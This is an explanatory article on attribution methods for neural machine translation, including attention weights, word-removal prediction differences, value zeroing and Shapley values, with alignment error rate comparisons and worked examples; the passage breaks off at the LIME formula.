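# Attributing neural translations to source words by input perturbation and saliency

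## How translation models predict words, and what attribution asks

Attribution in neural machine translation is the attempt to identify which words of a source sentence led a model to produce each word of its translation. Older, statistical translation systems already contained this information. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, recounts how those systems learned explicit links between the words of sentence pairs and derived their tables of phrase translations from the links. A neural model has no such table. It is a single network that translates from end to end, so researchers have to infer where a word came from using the network's behaviour or its internal numbers.

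Researchers have mostly tried two ways to attribute predictions to input words. They remove or change words in the input and measure how the prediction changes, or they compute the prediction's gradient, or rate of change, with respect to the input words. Most of the foundational experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used models that are small by today's standards.

### Predicting one word at a time

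The source sentence is the text that the model translates, and the target sentence is its translation. Software first cuts both into word pieces. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) explains that neural models typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, while new words can always enter a language. The paper's solution was byte pair encoding, a compression algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. This keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2019) gives an example in which the German verb "herauspicken" (to pick out) is split into five pieces: "her", "au", "sp", "ick" and "en". The pieces need not mean anything, so a method that scores pieces also needs a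 rule for converting piece scores into word scores.

Each piece has an embedding, a learned vector that represents it at the model's input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design that most later models follow. Its embeddings have 512 numbers each, and the model adds a code for the piece's position to each embedding. A stack of six layers, the encoder, turns these embeddings into new vectors, one for each source position. Every encoder layer mixes in information from all the other positions, so the output vector at a word's position also reflects the words around it.

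A second stack of six layers, the decoder, writes the translation from left to right. At each step it takes in the encoder's vectors and the target prefix, meaning the target words already produced, and computes a probability for every piece in the vocabulary. The system picks a piece, appends it to the prefix and repeats the step until it produces a marker for the end of the sentence. With $x$ for the source sentence, $y_t$ for the target word at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix before it, the probability of a whole translation is a product:

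$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

For the German "das alte Haus" and the English "the old house", the product has three factors (leaving out the end marker): the probability of "the" given the German, of "old" given the German and "the", and of "house" given the German and "the old". Each factor after the first depends on both the source sentence and the English already written, and a fluent model can sometimes predict the next word from the English alone.

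A translation can include a word that did not have the highest probability at its step. This is because most systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and returns the one with the best overall score. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, conclude that a good attribution method should work for any target word, whether or not the model ranked it first.

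### Attribution maps, forced decoding and free decoding

An attribution score is a number representing how much one source word contributed to the prediction of one target word. The attribution map is the table of these scores for every pair of source and target words. For example, *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) describes a model whose training data did not contain the German verb "einkesselte" (closed in on). The model received the verb in the pieces "ein", "kes", "sel" and "te", and produced a translation in which the police "stabbed" him. A reader should be able to tell from the scores for "stabbed" whether the model drew on one of those pieces, on "Polizei" (police), or on little in the source.

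Before computing a map, a researcher must choose which translation to explain. In forced decoding, the researcher supplies a finished translation, usually written by a human, and at each step feeds the model the words so far and records the probability of the next one. In free decoding, the researcher explains a translation the model has produced itself. Ding and colleagues describe drawbacks to both methods. Forced decoding can require explaining a word to which the model assigns low probability, which yields noisy scores. Free decoding avoids this, but the model's output has no existing human annotations to check the scores against. Ding and colleagues therefore used automatic annotation for free decoding, while Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, annotated the model's translations of 200 Chinese sentences by hand.

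### Word alignment and its error rate

Annotators supply a word alignment, which is a set of links between source and target words that translate each other. To compare an attribution map with this alignment, researchers usually link each target word to the source word with the highest score and discard the other scores. This method is crude because it links every target word, even an English "a" that corresponds to nothing in a Chinese source sentence, and it treats a slightly higher score the same as a much higher one.

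The standard measure of disagreement is the alignment error rate, or AER. Annotators sort their links into sure ones and possible ones, the latter for loose or ambiguous correspondences. Let $A$ be the set of predicted links, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the possible links, with every sure link counting as possible too. Then, in the form that Li gives,

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

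Suppose that for "das alte Haus" the annotators mark old–alte and house–Haus as sure and the–das as merely possible. A method predicts three links: the–das, old–alte and, wrongly, house–alte. One of its links is sure and two are at least possible, so the AER is 1 − (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.4, which papers report as 40. If the method had predicted house–Haus instead of house–alte, its AER would be 0. It would still be 0 if the method also left out the–das, because AER doesn't penalize missing a merely possible link.

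For comparison, Zenkel and colleagues measured German-to-English error rates of 21.0 for Giza++ and 28.4 for fast-align, two statistical word aligners that use no neural network. Many papers merge the alignments from two models that translate in opposite directions, which tends to lower the error rate. The error rates below are for a single direction unless otherwise noted.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

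An attribution can agree with a human annotator and still misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's process for reaching its prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

AER against human links measures plausibility, because annotators judge which words translate each other without knowing what the network used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness even in principle, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. When a prediction is wrong, human labels favour what the model should have done. An annotator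 would link the mistranslation "stabbed" to "einkesselte", but that link would not help explain why the model wrote "stabbed".

AER still provides some evidence about the model. A system that reliably translates "Haus" as "house" must get the information from somewhere, and for names and nouns the obvious place is the corresponding source word. An attribution method that repeatedly misses such links is therefore suspect unless something else explains the misses. When the model could have guessed a word from the target prefix, even a method that correctly describes the model may have a high error rate.

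Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so someone will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how far one can rely on an explanation for a given model, task or kind of input. There is still no agreed way to measure this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

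### Attention weights as a first answer

The cheapest candidate for an attribution map is one that the model computes anyway. Early encoder–decoder models squeezed the whole source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, replaced that vector with a fresh weighted sum at every step:

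$$c_t = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j} h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the encoder's vector at source position $j$, and the attention weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ are positive and add up to 1. The paper called the weights a soft alignment and printed them as grids. In one grid, the weights link "European Economic Area" to the French "zone économique européenne" in reverse order, as a bilingual reader would. People understandably took such grids for explanations.

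The network computes the attention weights for step $t$ from its state just before it produces the word at that step, so, as Ding and colleagues point out, the weights don't depend on which word it produces. For example, a model translating "das alte Haus" that has produced "the" could continue with "old" or "house" (as in "the house, which is old"). These come from different source words, so their attributions should differ, but their attention weights are identical. Removal and gradient methods can distinguish the two because they start from the probability of a specific target word.

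The timing problem can be avoided by reading the attention weights one step later, when the target word has become part of the decoder's input. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, did this with a Transformer and cut the AER for German to English from 33.3 to 20.9. Merging both directions lowered it to 17.9, about the same as Giza++ at 17.8. The method clearly succeeds at aligning words, but it is doubtful as an account of the prediction, since by then the network is predicting the following word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, object that the later weights reflect how closely the decoder's representation of the word it has just received resembles the encoder's vector for the source word, and are less useful for explaining what the source contributed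 to the output.

Attention can also consistently give the most weight to the wrong word in a model that translates well. Koehn and Knowles checked how often the source word with the most attention in pre-Transformer recurrent models was the one that fast-align had linked to the target word. The two matched between 72.5% and 78.0% of the time for five language directions, but only 14.9% of the time for German to English. In the German example they print, every link is off by one position. They knew of no intuitive explanation, and they had seen equally large divergences with other training data. Such a shift is possible because each encoder vector carries information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words around its position. A weight on position $j$ is therefore a weight on a mixture of information about several words, and the decoder can get information about a word from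 the position next to it.

With the Transformer, one must also choose which weights to read. Each of its six decoder layers has eight attention heads, and each head has its own set of weights over the source, so one translation yields 48 candidate maps. Li and colleagues summed the heads within each layer of a six-layer model and computed the AER for each layer. For comparison, they aligned words without a translation model, using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur in the same sentence pair than chance would predict.

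| Source of the alignment | AER, Chinese to English | AER, German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | 73.29 | 88.41 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 52.66 | 72.11 |
| Attention, layer 3 | 45.22 | 56.68 |
| Attention, layer 4 | 51.19 | 53.98 |
| Attention, layer 5 | 86.92 | 82.40 |
| Attention, layer 6 | 92.13 | 93.97 |
| Co-occurrence statistics | 65.66 | 52.95 |
| fast-align | 36.57 | 26.58 |

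From Chinese, three of the six layers do better than bare co-occurrence. From German, none does.

This table also doesn't establish that the middle layers are the best ones to read in every model. *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (2019) reports that the best alignments come from the penultimate layer. Chen and colleagues started from an error rate of 33.3 for that layer, while Li and colleagues measured 82.40 in the same translation direction. The final layer scored 53.4 in the experiments of Ding and colleagues, against 93.97 in the table. The layer where attention resembles alignment evidently varies from one trained model to the next, and researchers usually find it by testing every layer against human links. Chen and colleagues avoid the need for annotation by picking the pair of layers on which two models, translating in opposite directions, agree most.

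Much of the stray attention lets the decoder rely on the target prefix instead of the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced 60.6% of the errors in the best-aligning layer of a German–English Transformer to target words whose attention went to the end-of-sentence marker or the final punctuation mark. At one of these two positions, depending on the random seed of the training run, the vectors that the attention heads pass on had a length of almost zero. A large weight on such a vector adds almost nothing to the sum, so the decoder relies on the target prefix, as when it predicts "gentlemen" after "ladies and". A heavy weight on the full stop therefore means that the source is contributing little at that step, the opposite of what a naive reading of the map suggests. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention aligns words poorly but is informative about the model. Attention also does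 well in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026), which judges maps by their usefulness to a second model.

Attention weights are even harder to interpret in large language models, which now do much translation. Most have no separate encoder. The source sentence is in the prompt along with the instructions and the translation so far, and the same attention heads process all of it. In the models that *Translation Heads* (2026) examines, only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, contribute markedly to recovering the correct next word of a translation. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system that translates speech as it arrives and uses only eight heads for each language pair. In its diagnostic examples, an average of 17% of the attention fell on the source sentence and 81% elsewhere in the prompt. To find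 the eight heads, its developers first had another language model, GPT-5-mini, supply the word alignments.

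## Removing one source word and measuring the change in probability

The most direct alternative to reading attention weights is to remove a source word, run the model again and measure how much the probability of a target word falls. This measure, called the prediction difference, is the target word's probability with the full source sentence minus its probability with that source word removed.

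### From image patches to source words

The method began outside translation, in a 2008 paper by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) applied it to networks that classify images. Zintgraf and colleagues measure how much a patch of pixels contributes to the label "cockatoo" by comparing the label's probability given the whole image with its probability when the patch is unknown. Few classifiers accept images with missing pixels, and retraining a large network for every patch is impractical, so they simulate the patch's absence by filling it with other possible contents and averaging the predictions. With ten fillings per patch, one image took between 20 and 70 minutes on average, depending on the network.

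Researchers were removing words from language models' inputs at about the same time. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) erased words and phrases to find which ones a decision depended on. It also looked for erasures that improved a decision, since these point to words the model was wrongly relying on.

Li and colleagues carried the method over to translation in 2019. With $x_{\setminus j}$ for the source sentence without its word $x_j$, their score for the source word $x_j$ and the target word $y_t$ is

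$$R(y_t, x_j) = P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\setminus j})$$

The target prefix $y_{<t}$ is the same in both terms, so any difference comes from the change to the source. To fill a whole attribution map, a researcher fixes a translation, either a human one or the model's own, then runs the model on the full source and records the probability of every target word. The researcher then removes one source word, runs the model again on the same translation and subtracts the new probabilities from the old. This gives the removed word's score for every target word. Repeating the removal for each word in a 20-word source sentence brings the total to 21 runs.

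This method takes little time on a single sentence. In *Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment*, Zouhar and Pylypenko (2021) needed an average of 1.5 seconds per sentence pair on a CPU, using small models built for speed. But the time adds up over a large corpus. Nourbakhsh and colleagues needed maps for 220,000 sentence pairs in each of three language pairs, and they left many methods of this family out of their comparison because of the running time.

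The score lies between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues interpret 1 as meaning that the source word completely determines the target word, 0 as no effect, and −1 as meaning that the two words exclude each other. The score is positive if removing the source word makes the target word less likely, and negative if removing it makes the target word more likely.

In practice the range of scores is narrower, because a probability cannot fall below zero. If a target word starts at a probability of 0.02, none of its source words can score above 0.02. A tiny disturbance can then determine which source word scores highest, which helps explain why forced decoding yields noisy scores. A score of 0 does not always mean that the model ignored the word, since another source word may supply the same information.

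### A worked example

The German sentence "Er sitzt auf der Bank" means "He is sitting on the bench", but "Bank" can also mean a financial institution. Suppose that a model has written "He is sitting on the" and gives these (invented) probabilities for the next word:

| Source sentence | P("bench") | Score for "bench" | P("bank") | Score for "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.70 | | 0.20 | |
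| Without "Bank" | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Without "sitzt" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

"Bank" has the highest score for "bench", and an annotator would link the same two words. "Sitzt" (sits) also has a substantial score, although it doesn't mean "bench". The verb helps the model choose between the two meanings of "Bank", because a sentence about sitting is more likely to mention a bench than a financial institution. In the column for "bank", the score for "sitzt" has the opposite sign because the verb makes that translation less likely.

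The two columns are connected because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that a label's probability can fall either because the network has less evidence for it or because a competing label has become more likely. When the candidate labels in their work were kinds of elephant, the ears stood out because they distinguished one kind from another. A prediction difference for "bench" likewise combines evidence for "bench" with evidence against the other words the model might have written.

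The scores for "bench" add up to 0.95, more than its original probability of 0.70. Each removal starts from the complete sentence, so effects that depend on both words are counted twice, and the scores are not shares of a total. The score for "sitzt" may also understate how much sitting matters, because "sitting" remains in the target prefix after "sitzt" is removed from the source.

A word alignment made from this map would link "bench" to "Bank" and discard the 0.30, the part that explains how the model resolved the ambiguity.

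### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

Not everyone subtracts plain probabilities. Zouhar and Pylypenko subtract log-probabilities, which has no upper or lower limit. Zintgraf and colleagues compare the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and call the result the weight of evidence. The choice changes which effects look large, as a few cases show (with logarithms to base 2):

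| Probability before and after removal | Difference in probability | Difference in log-probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.05 | 0.65 | 3.81 | 5.47 |
| 0.70 to 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 0.010 to 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| 0.999 to 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 3.33 |

A plain difference in probability is easy to interpret and stays near zero for words the model was very unlikely to produce. A difference in log-probability measures the factor by which the probability shrank, so a fall from 0.010 to 0.001 counts almost as much as the loss of "Bank". A difference in log-odds is also sensitive to small drops in probabilities close to 1.

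The choice of scale doesn't affect the order of the source words for a single target word. All the scores for that target word start from the same full-sentence probability, so the source word whose removal leaves the lowest probability ranks first on any of the three scales. Li and colleagues would therefore have obtained the same alignments with logarithms. The scale matters when scores are compared across target words, as in some of Zouhar and Pylypenko's rules, which choose the best target word for each source word. On a logarithmic scale, these rules can choose an improbable target word even though its probability barely changes.

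### Ways to remove a word

The formula does not define what it means for a source word to be absent. A translation model always takes a sequence of embeddings as input, and researchers have tried several ways of constructing one without a given word.

Deleting "sitzt" leaves the model with "Er auf der Bank", in which every word after "Er" has moved one place to the left and has a different position code. The change in probability then reflects both the lost word and the shift. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids deletion in large language models partly for this reason. It leaves the sequence as it is and blocks attention to the chosen position, so that no other position can use information from it.

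Replacing the source word with an unknown-word token keeps the other words in place. Zouhar and Pylypenko note that models working with word pieces do not need such a token, although the software still reserves one. The model may therefore have learned little about the token's meaning in training. Replacing the word's embedding vector with zeros also preserves the other words' positions.

Sampled replacement is the closest to Zintgraf and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues replace $x_j$ with random words, drawn in proportion to their frequency in the source side of the training data, and average the resulting probabilities. Averaging over the full vocabulary of up to 30,000 entries would be too slow, so they tested how many samples are enough. For Chinese to English, the AER was 44.92 with one sample, 43.30 with two, 42.42 with four, 41.83 with 20 and 41.73 with 50. A single zero embedding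 reached 41.77, about as good as 50 samples with a fiftieth of the computation, and they used it from then on.

That comparison shows that zeros and random words lead to similar alignments. The scores themselves may still differ, because AER depends only on which source word scores highest. Random words also aren't a neutral way to represent a missing word. When they are drawn by frequency, most will be articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, and a sentence like "Er sitzt auf der und" (he sits on the and) is no more natural than one with a word zeroed out.

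Zouhar and Pylypenko tried both deleting the source word and replacing it with the unknown-word token, on Czech–English and English–German. Both did worse than a cruder method, which gives the model one source word as the entire input and measures the probability of each target word as the complete translation. This method reached an AER of 34 on Czech–English, using the best target words for each source word. Attention had a lower AER, 29, but the model's developers had trained its attention to match existing word alignments.

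Translating words in isolation is like looking them up in the model's internal dictionary. It can align "Bank" with "bench", but it can't show that "sitzt" made "bench" more likely in this sentence, because "Bank" and "sitzt" never appear in the same input.

### Error rates on human translations and on the model's own

On human reference translations, prediction difference with a zero embedding aligns words better than attention but worse than fast-align. Li and colleagues also trained an explicit alignment model, which learns to predict fast-align's links from the translation model's internal vectors. All three neural methods in the table use the same kind of six-layer Transformer.

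| Method | AER, Chinese to English | AER, German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 45.22 | 53.98 |
| Prediction difference | 41.77 | 42.81 |
| Explicit alignment model | 38.88 | 39.25 |
| fast-align | 36.57 | 26.58 |

Prediction difference has a larger advantage over attention than the Chinese figures show, because it requires no choice of layer. In German, it trails fast-align by 16 points, which looks bad for a method that is supposed to reveal which source words a model uses to produce each word of its translation.

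The ranking changes when the methods are tested on the model's own translations instead of the references. On the 200 Chinese–English translations that Li and colleagues annotated by hand, prediction difference had an AER of 20.44, fast-align 25.23 and the explicit alignment model 29.77. Li and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers with the ones in the table, since different translations have different correct alignments. Fast-align, which doesn't use the translation model, also did much better on these translations than on the references, so they were probably easier to align in general. The ranking is more informative than the size of the drop in AER. Prediction difference was 5.2 points behind fast-align on the references and 4.8 points ahead on the model's own translations.

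A likely reason is that the model mostly gives high probabilities to words it generates itself, which leaves room for large differences between source words. When Li and colleagues grouped words in the reference translations by the probability the model gave them, error rates generally fell as the probability rose. The evidence is still thin, with 200 sentences from one language pair and no German counterpart, but it suggests that the poor results on references come partly from testing the method on words the model would not have generated.

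### Unnatural inputs

With all of these removals, the probability of "bench" may fall because information is missing or because the input is unlike anything the model saw in training. A translation model learns from complete sentences, and "Er auf der Bank" is incomplete.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) describes a film-review classifier that rated "It's also, clearly, great fun." as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the comma before "great" with a padding token, which acts as an empty slot, lowered the probability to 0.890, so by this measure the comma contributed 0.089. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the unfamiliarity of the altered input, since networks tend to assign lower probabilities to their predictions on such inputs. They conclude that erasure exaggerates the importance of trivial words.

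Whether this makes the score wrong depends on what the score is for. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, concede that for one trained model, replacing the word undoubtedly caused the prediction to change. They object that training never fixed the model's response to such an input, so the response depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training. Readers expect an attribution to show what the model learned from its data, but part of the score reflects these accidents instead.

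Hase and colleagues also measured how much the method of removing words matters. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from the inputs of text classifiers and recorded the loss of accuracy, assuming that a more natural removal lowers accuracy less. The two methods that lowered it least were blocking attention to the words and replacing them with a mask token. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 percentage points worse than the mask token. This is a reason for caution about zero embeddings, but those experiments removed at least a fifth of the text. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted one word at a time from the inputs of three classifiers and found that accuracy fell by only 1.1 to 4.9 points, so deleting one word evidently doesn't disrupt a classifier much. It disrupts translation more, because most source words have to appear in the output in some form, but neither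 experiment tested translation.

In reply, Li and colleagues suggest that a zero embedding resembles what the model processed during training with dropout, which could explain why it works as well as 50 samples. Dropout, a common training method, sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero so that the network does not depend too much on any of them.

Standard dropout does little to prepare a translation model for the removal of a source word, because it zeroes individual numbers in an embedding rather than the whole embedding. The original Transformer drops each number with a probability of 0.1, so the chance of losing all 512 numbers of one embedding at once is 1 in $10^{512}$. The model is therefore trained on damaged words but practically never on input with a word missing. Some developers also blank entire words during training, which does prepare their models for removal.

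Experiments by Hase and colleagues support that version of the argument. When they added to the training data copies of the examples with most of the words removed, the classifiers became up to 22.9 points more accurate on such inputs, and the differences between ways of removing words almost disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average. However, the model has to be trained for the purpose, so this does not help explain an existing translation system.

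According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), large language models that write text from left to right never learned to read zero embeddings or padding tokens as missing information. The model in that paper learned to read a mask token this way because its training repeatedly replaced pieces of text with one. It is less clear how much this difference matters in practice. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares attribution methods on large language models by removing the pieces of text they score highly. On the LLaMA and Qwen models, its methods ranked the same against the alternatives when padding tokens were used instead of zero embeddings. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), however, advises comparing results only when they use the same kind of removal.

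### Replacing the word with a plausible one

Kim and colleagues propose to avoid unnatural inputs altogether by filling the gap with candidate words from BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words. They put each candidate into the sentence, record the resulting prediction and average the predictions, weighting each by the probability BERT assigns to the candidate. This is in effect sampled replacement with words that fit the context. For "Er sitzt auf der ___", the candidates would mostly be things one can sit on, such as "Couch" or "Treppe" (stairs), whereas sampling by frequency might supply "und".

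The method requires many model runs. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 pieces, and even after Kim and colleagues dropped all candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001, an average of 791 remained for each word. A source sentence of 20 words would need almost 16,000 runs. Pham and colleagues later found that using only the ten most likely candidates leads to the same conclusions, which reduces this to about 200. Kim and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of sentiment and of logical relations between sentences. It gave neutral words an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for zero erasure. They mention translation only as a possible application.

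Pham and colleagues repeated the experiments and found no evidence that plausible replacements work better than deletion. Kim and colleagues had judged the scores with a test that itself replaces words with BERT's suggestions, which favours a method that does the same. When Pham and colleagues used a test that deletes words instead, deletion scored higher. On tests that avoid this bias, plausible replacement was no better, and its scores agreed less than deletion's with the words that people had marked as important.

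Pham and colleagues also identify a flaw that follows from the arithmetic. Let $p$ be the probability of the target word with the full sentence, $q$ the likelihood that BERT gives to the original source word, and $a$ the average probability of the target word over all the other candidates. The score is then

$$p - \big(q\,p + (1-q)\,a\big) = (1-q)(p-a)$$

If BERT predicts the original word with high confidence, $q$ is close to 1 and the score is close to 0, no matter how much the model relied on the word. In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT restores "hot" with a likelihood of 0.9997, so the word's score shrinks to 0.0003 of what it would otherwise be. The score for "hot" stayed near zero all three times they replaced the classifier's final layer with random numbers.

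This would be a serious problem in translation, where fixed expressions are common. In "die Vereinigten Staaten von Amerika", a language model can almost always guess "Staaten" from the surrounding words, so "Staaten" would get almost no credit for "States". The reduction is milder for "Bank". Suppose BERT gives the original word a likelihood of 0.2, and "bench" has a probability of 0.05 with the other candidates. The score is then 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52. Using random words, as Li and colleagues do, largely avoids the problem, because $q$ is then the word's overall frequency, which is tiny for most words.

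Zintgraf and colleagues had noticed the same behaviour in images. When they filled a patch with contents that matched its surroundings, pixels that were easy to guess lost importance and the maps concentrated more closely on the object, which they considered an advantage. Their score measures what a feature adds to everything around it, whereas Pham and colleagues want to know whether the model used the feature at all. That is usually the relevant question when tracing a translation to its source words, and deleting a word or setting its embedding to zero comes closer to testing it.

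### Removing a word inside the network

Value zeroing removes a word's contribution inside the network's layers instead of removing the word from the input. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced it on the grounds that the vector at each position in a Transformer determines both how much attention the position attracts and what information it passes on. Removing a word from the input therefore redirects attention among the remaining words, so the result no longer shows how the model processed the original sentence.

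Each position contributes a value vector to attention's weighted sum. Value zeroing sets the value vector of word $j$ to zero in every attention head of a layer and leaves all the weights as they were. The rest of the layer then runs normally. With $\tilde{x}_i$ for the layer's original output at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ for its output after the removal, the score is the cosine distance between the two:

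$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

The 2023 paper tested the method on BERT and two similar models, using sentences in which a single word determines the right answer, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", where the choice is between "do" and "does". Value zeroing gave such words more weight than the other ways of measuring how a layer mixes information, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. The paper also compared value zeroing scores, combined across layers, with the fall in probability after replacing each input word with an unknown-word token. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 for a version trained further on the task. These were the highest values of any method compared, but they are low, so removing a word inside the network and removing it at the input often rank the words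 differently.

Researchers have since applied value zeroing to other models. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) used it to trace which words shape a language model's representation of a later word. Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied it to two translation models and averaged the scores over the layers. On maps from mBART, a multilingual model with 610 million parameters, value zeroing helped their second model more than any other attribution method did in all three language pairs.

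Cosine distance has two limitations as a measure of which source words produced a given target word. First, it measures how much a vector changes, but not whether the change made the target word more or less likely. It therefore has no sign and, like an attention weight, would be the same for "bench" and "bank". Second, removing "Bank" between encoder and decoder deletes the encoder's vector at that position, which also carries information about neighbouring words, while traces of "Bank" remain at other positions. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes value zeroing in large language models as a direct measure of the effect on the model's prediction. Such a score overcomes the first limitation because it is again a prediction difference, with the word removed inside the network instead of at the input.

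## Changing several source words at once

Removing one source word at a time misses the influence of words that provide the same cue. In the German sentence "Die Bank im Park ist aus Holz" (the bench in the park is made of wood), "Bank" can mean "bench" or "bank", and "Park" and "Holz" (wood) each indicate a bench. Suppose that, after writing "The", a translation model gives "bench" a probability of 0.90 when the source contains both cues, 0.88 when it contains only one and 0.10 when it contains neither (these numbers are invented). "Park" and "Holz" then each have a prediction difference of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, so both look irrelevant, even though removing them together lowers the probability of "bench" by 0.80.

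A researcher can detect this by removing words in groups, but then needs a rule for dividing a group's effect among its words.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. In translation, they divide credit for a target word among the source words. The researcher starts with all the source words missing, adds them back one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the probability of the target word. A source word's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

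If the two cues are the only words to add back, there are two orders. Adding "Park" first raises the probability of "bench" from 0.10 to 0.88, a change of 0.78. Adding it after "Holz" raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.90, a change of 0.02. The average is (0.78 + 0.02)/2 = 0.40, and by symmetry "Holz" also gets 0.40.

For a sentence with a set $N$ of $n$ source words, let $v(S)$ be the probability of the target word when only the words in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $j$ is

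$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $j$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used version for machine learning. They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a baseline plus one contribution per input feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The baseline and the contributions must add up to the prediction. A feature missing from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. Single removal fails the first condition. Its scores here add up to 0.04, although the cues together contribute 0.80, and for "Er sitzt auf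 der Bank" they added up to more than the whole probability.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit this way. They told 52 people about three men who won $5 because the best of them had answered five questions correctly. The second man had answered four and the third none. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, whereas removing one man at a time gives $1, $0 and $0. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This supports the plausibility of Shapley values, but gives little evidence about their faithfulness to a neural network.

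Shapley values can also hide something that single removal reveals. When two cues are interchangeable, each gets half of their joint effect, no matter how the effect arises:

| How the cues work | P with neither | P with one | P with both | Single removal, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
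| Both are necessary | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

A researcher can tell these cases apart by computing both scores. Shapley values also shrink as more words have the same effect, because those words share the credit. If ten source words could each settle the choice of "bench" alone, each would get only about 0.08. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces a language model's output to passages in a long prompt, proves that a passage still has a Shapley value above zero even when any one of several passages would be enough.

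The main practical obstacle is the number of subsets. Each word can be present or absent, so a sentence of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets. A 20-word sentence therefore needs 1,048,576 model runs, compared with 21 for single removal. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes the usual solution, which is to average over a small random sample of orders. With 100 orders, a 20-word sentence takes about 1,900 runs. Each order gives "Park" either 0.78 or 0.02, so its estimated score after 100 orders still has a standard error of about 0.04. The sampled inputs also lack half of their words on average, so the doubts about unnatural inputs are more serious here than for single removal.

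### LIME and KernelSHAP

Another approach is to remove random groups of words and fit a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed this for classifiers under the name LIME. The method draws random subsets of the words in a text, records the classifier's prediction for each subset, and fits a linear model that predicts the result from which words are present. Subsets closer to the original text get more weight. The coefficient of each word is its attribution score. The fit minimizes

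$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_j \phi_j z_j\Big)^2$$

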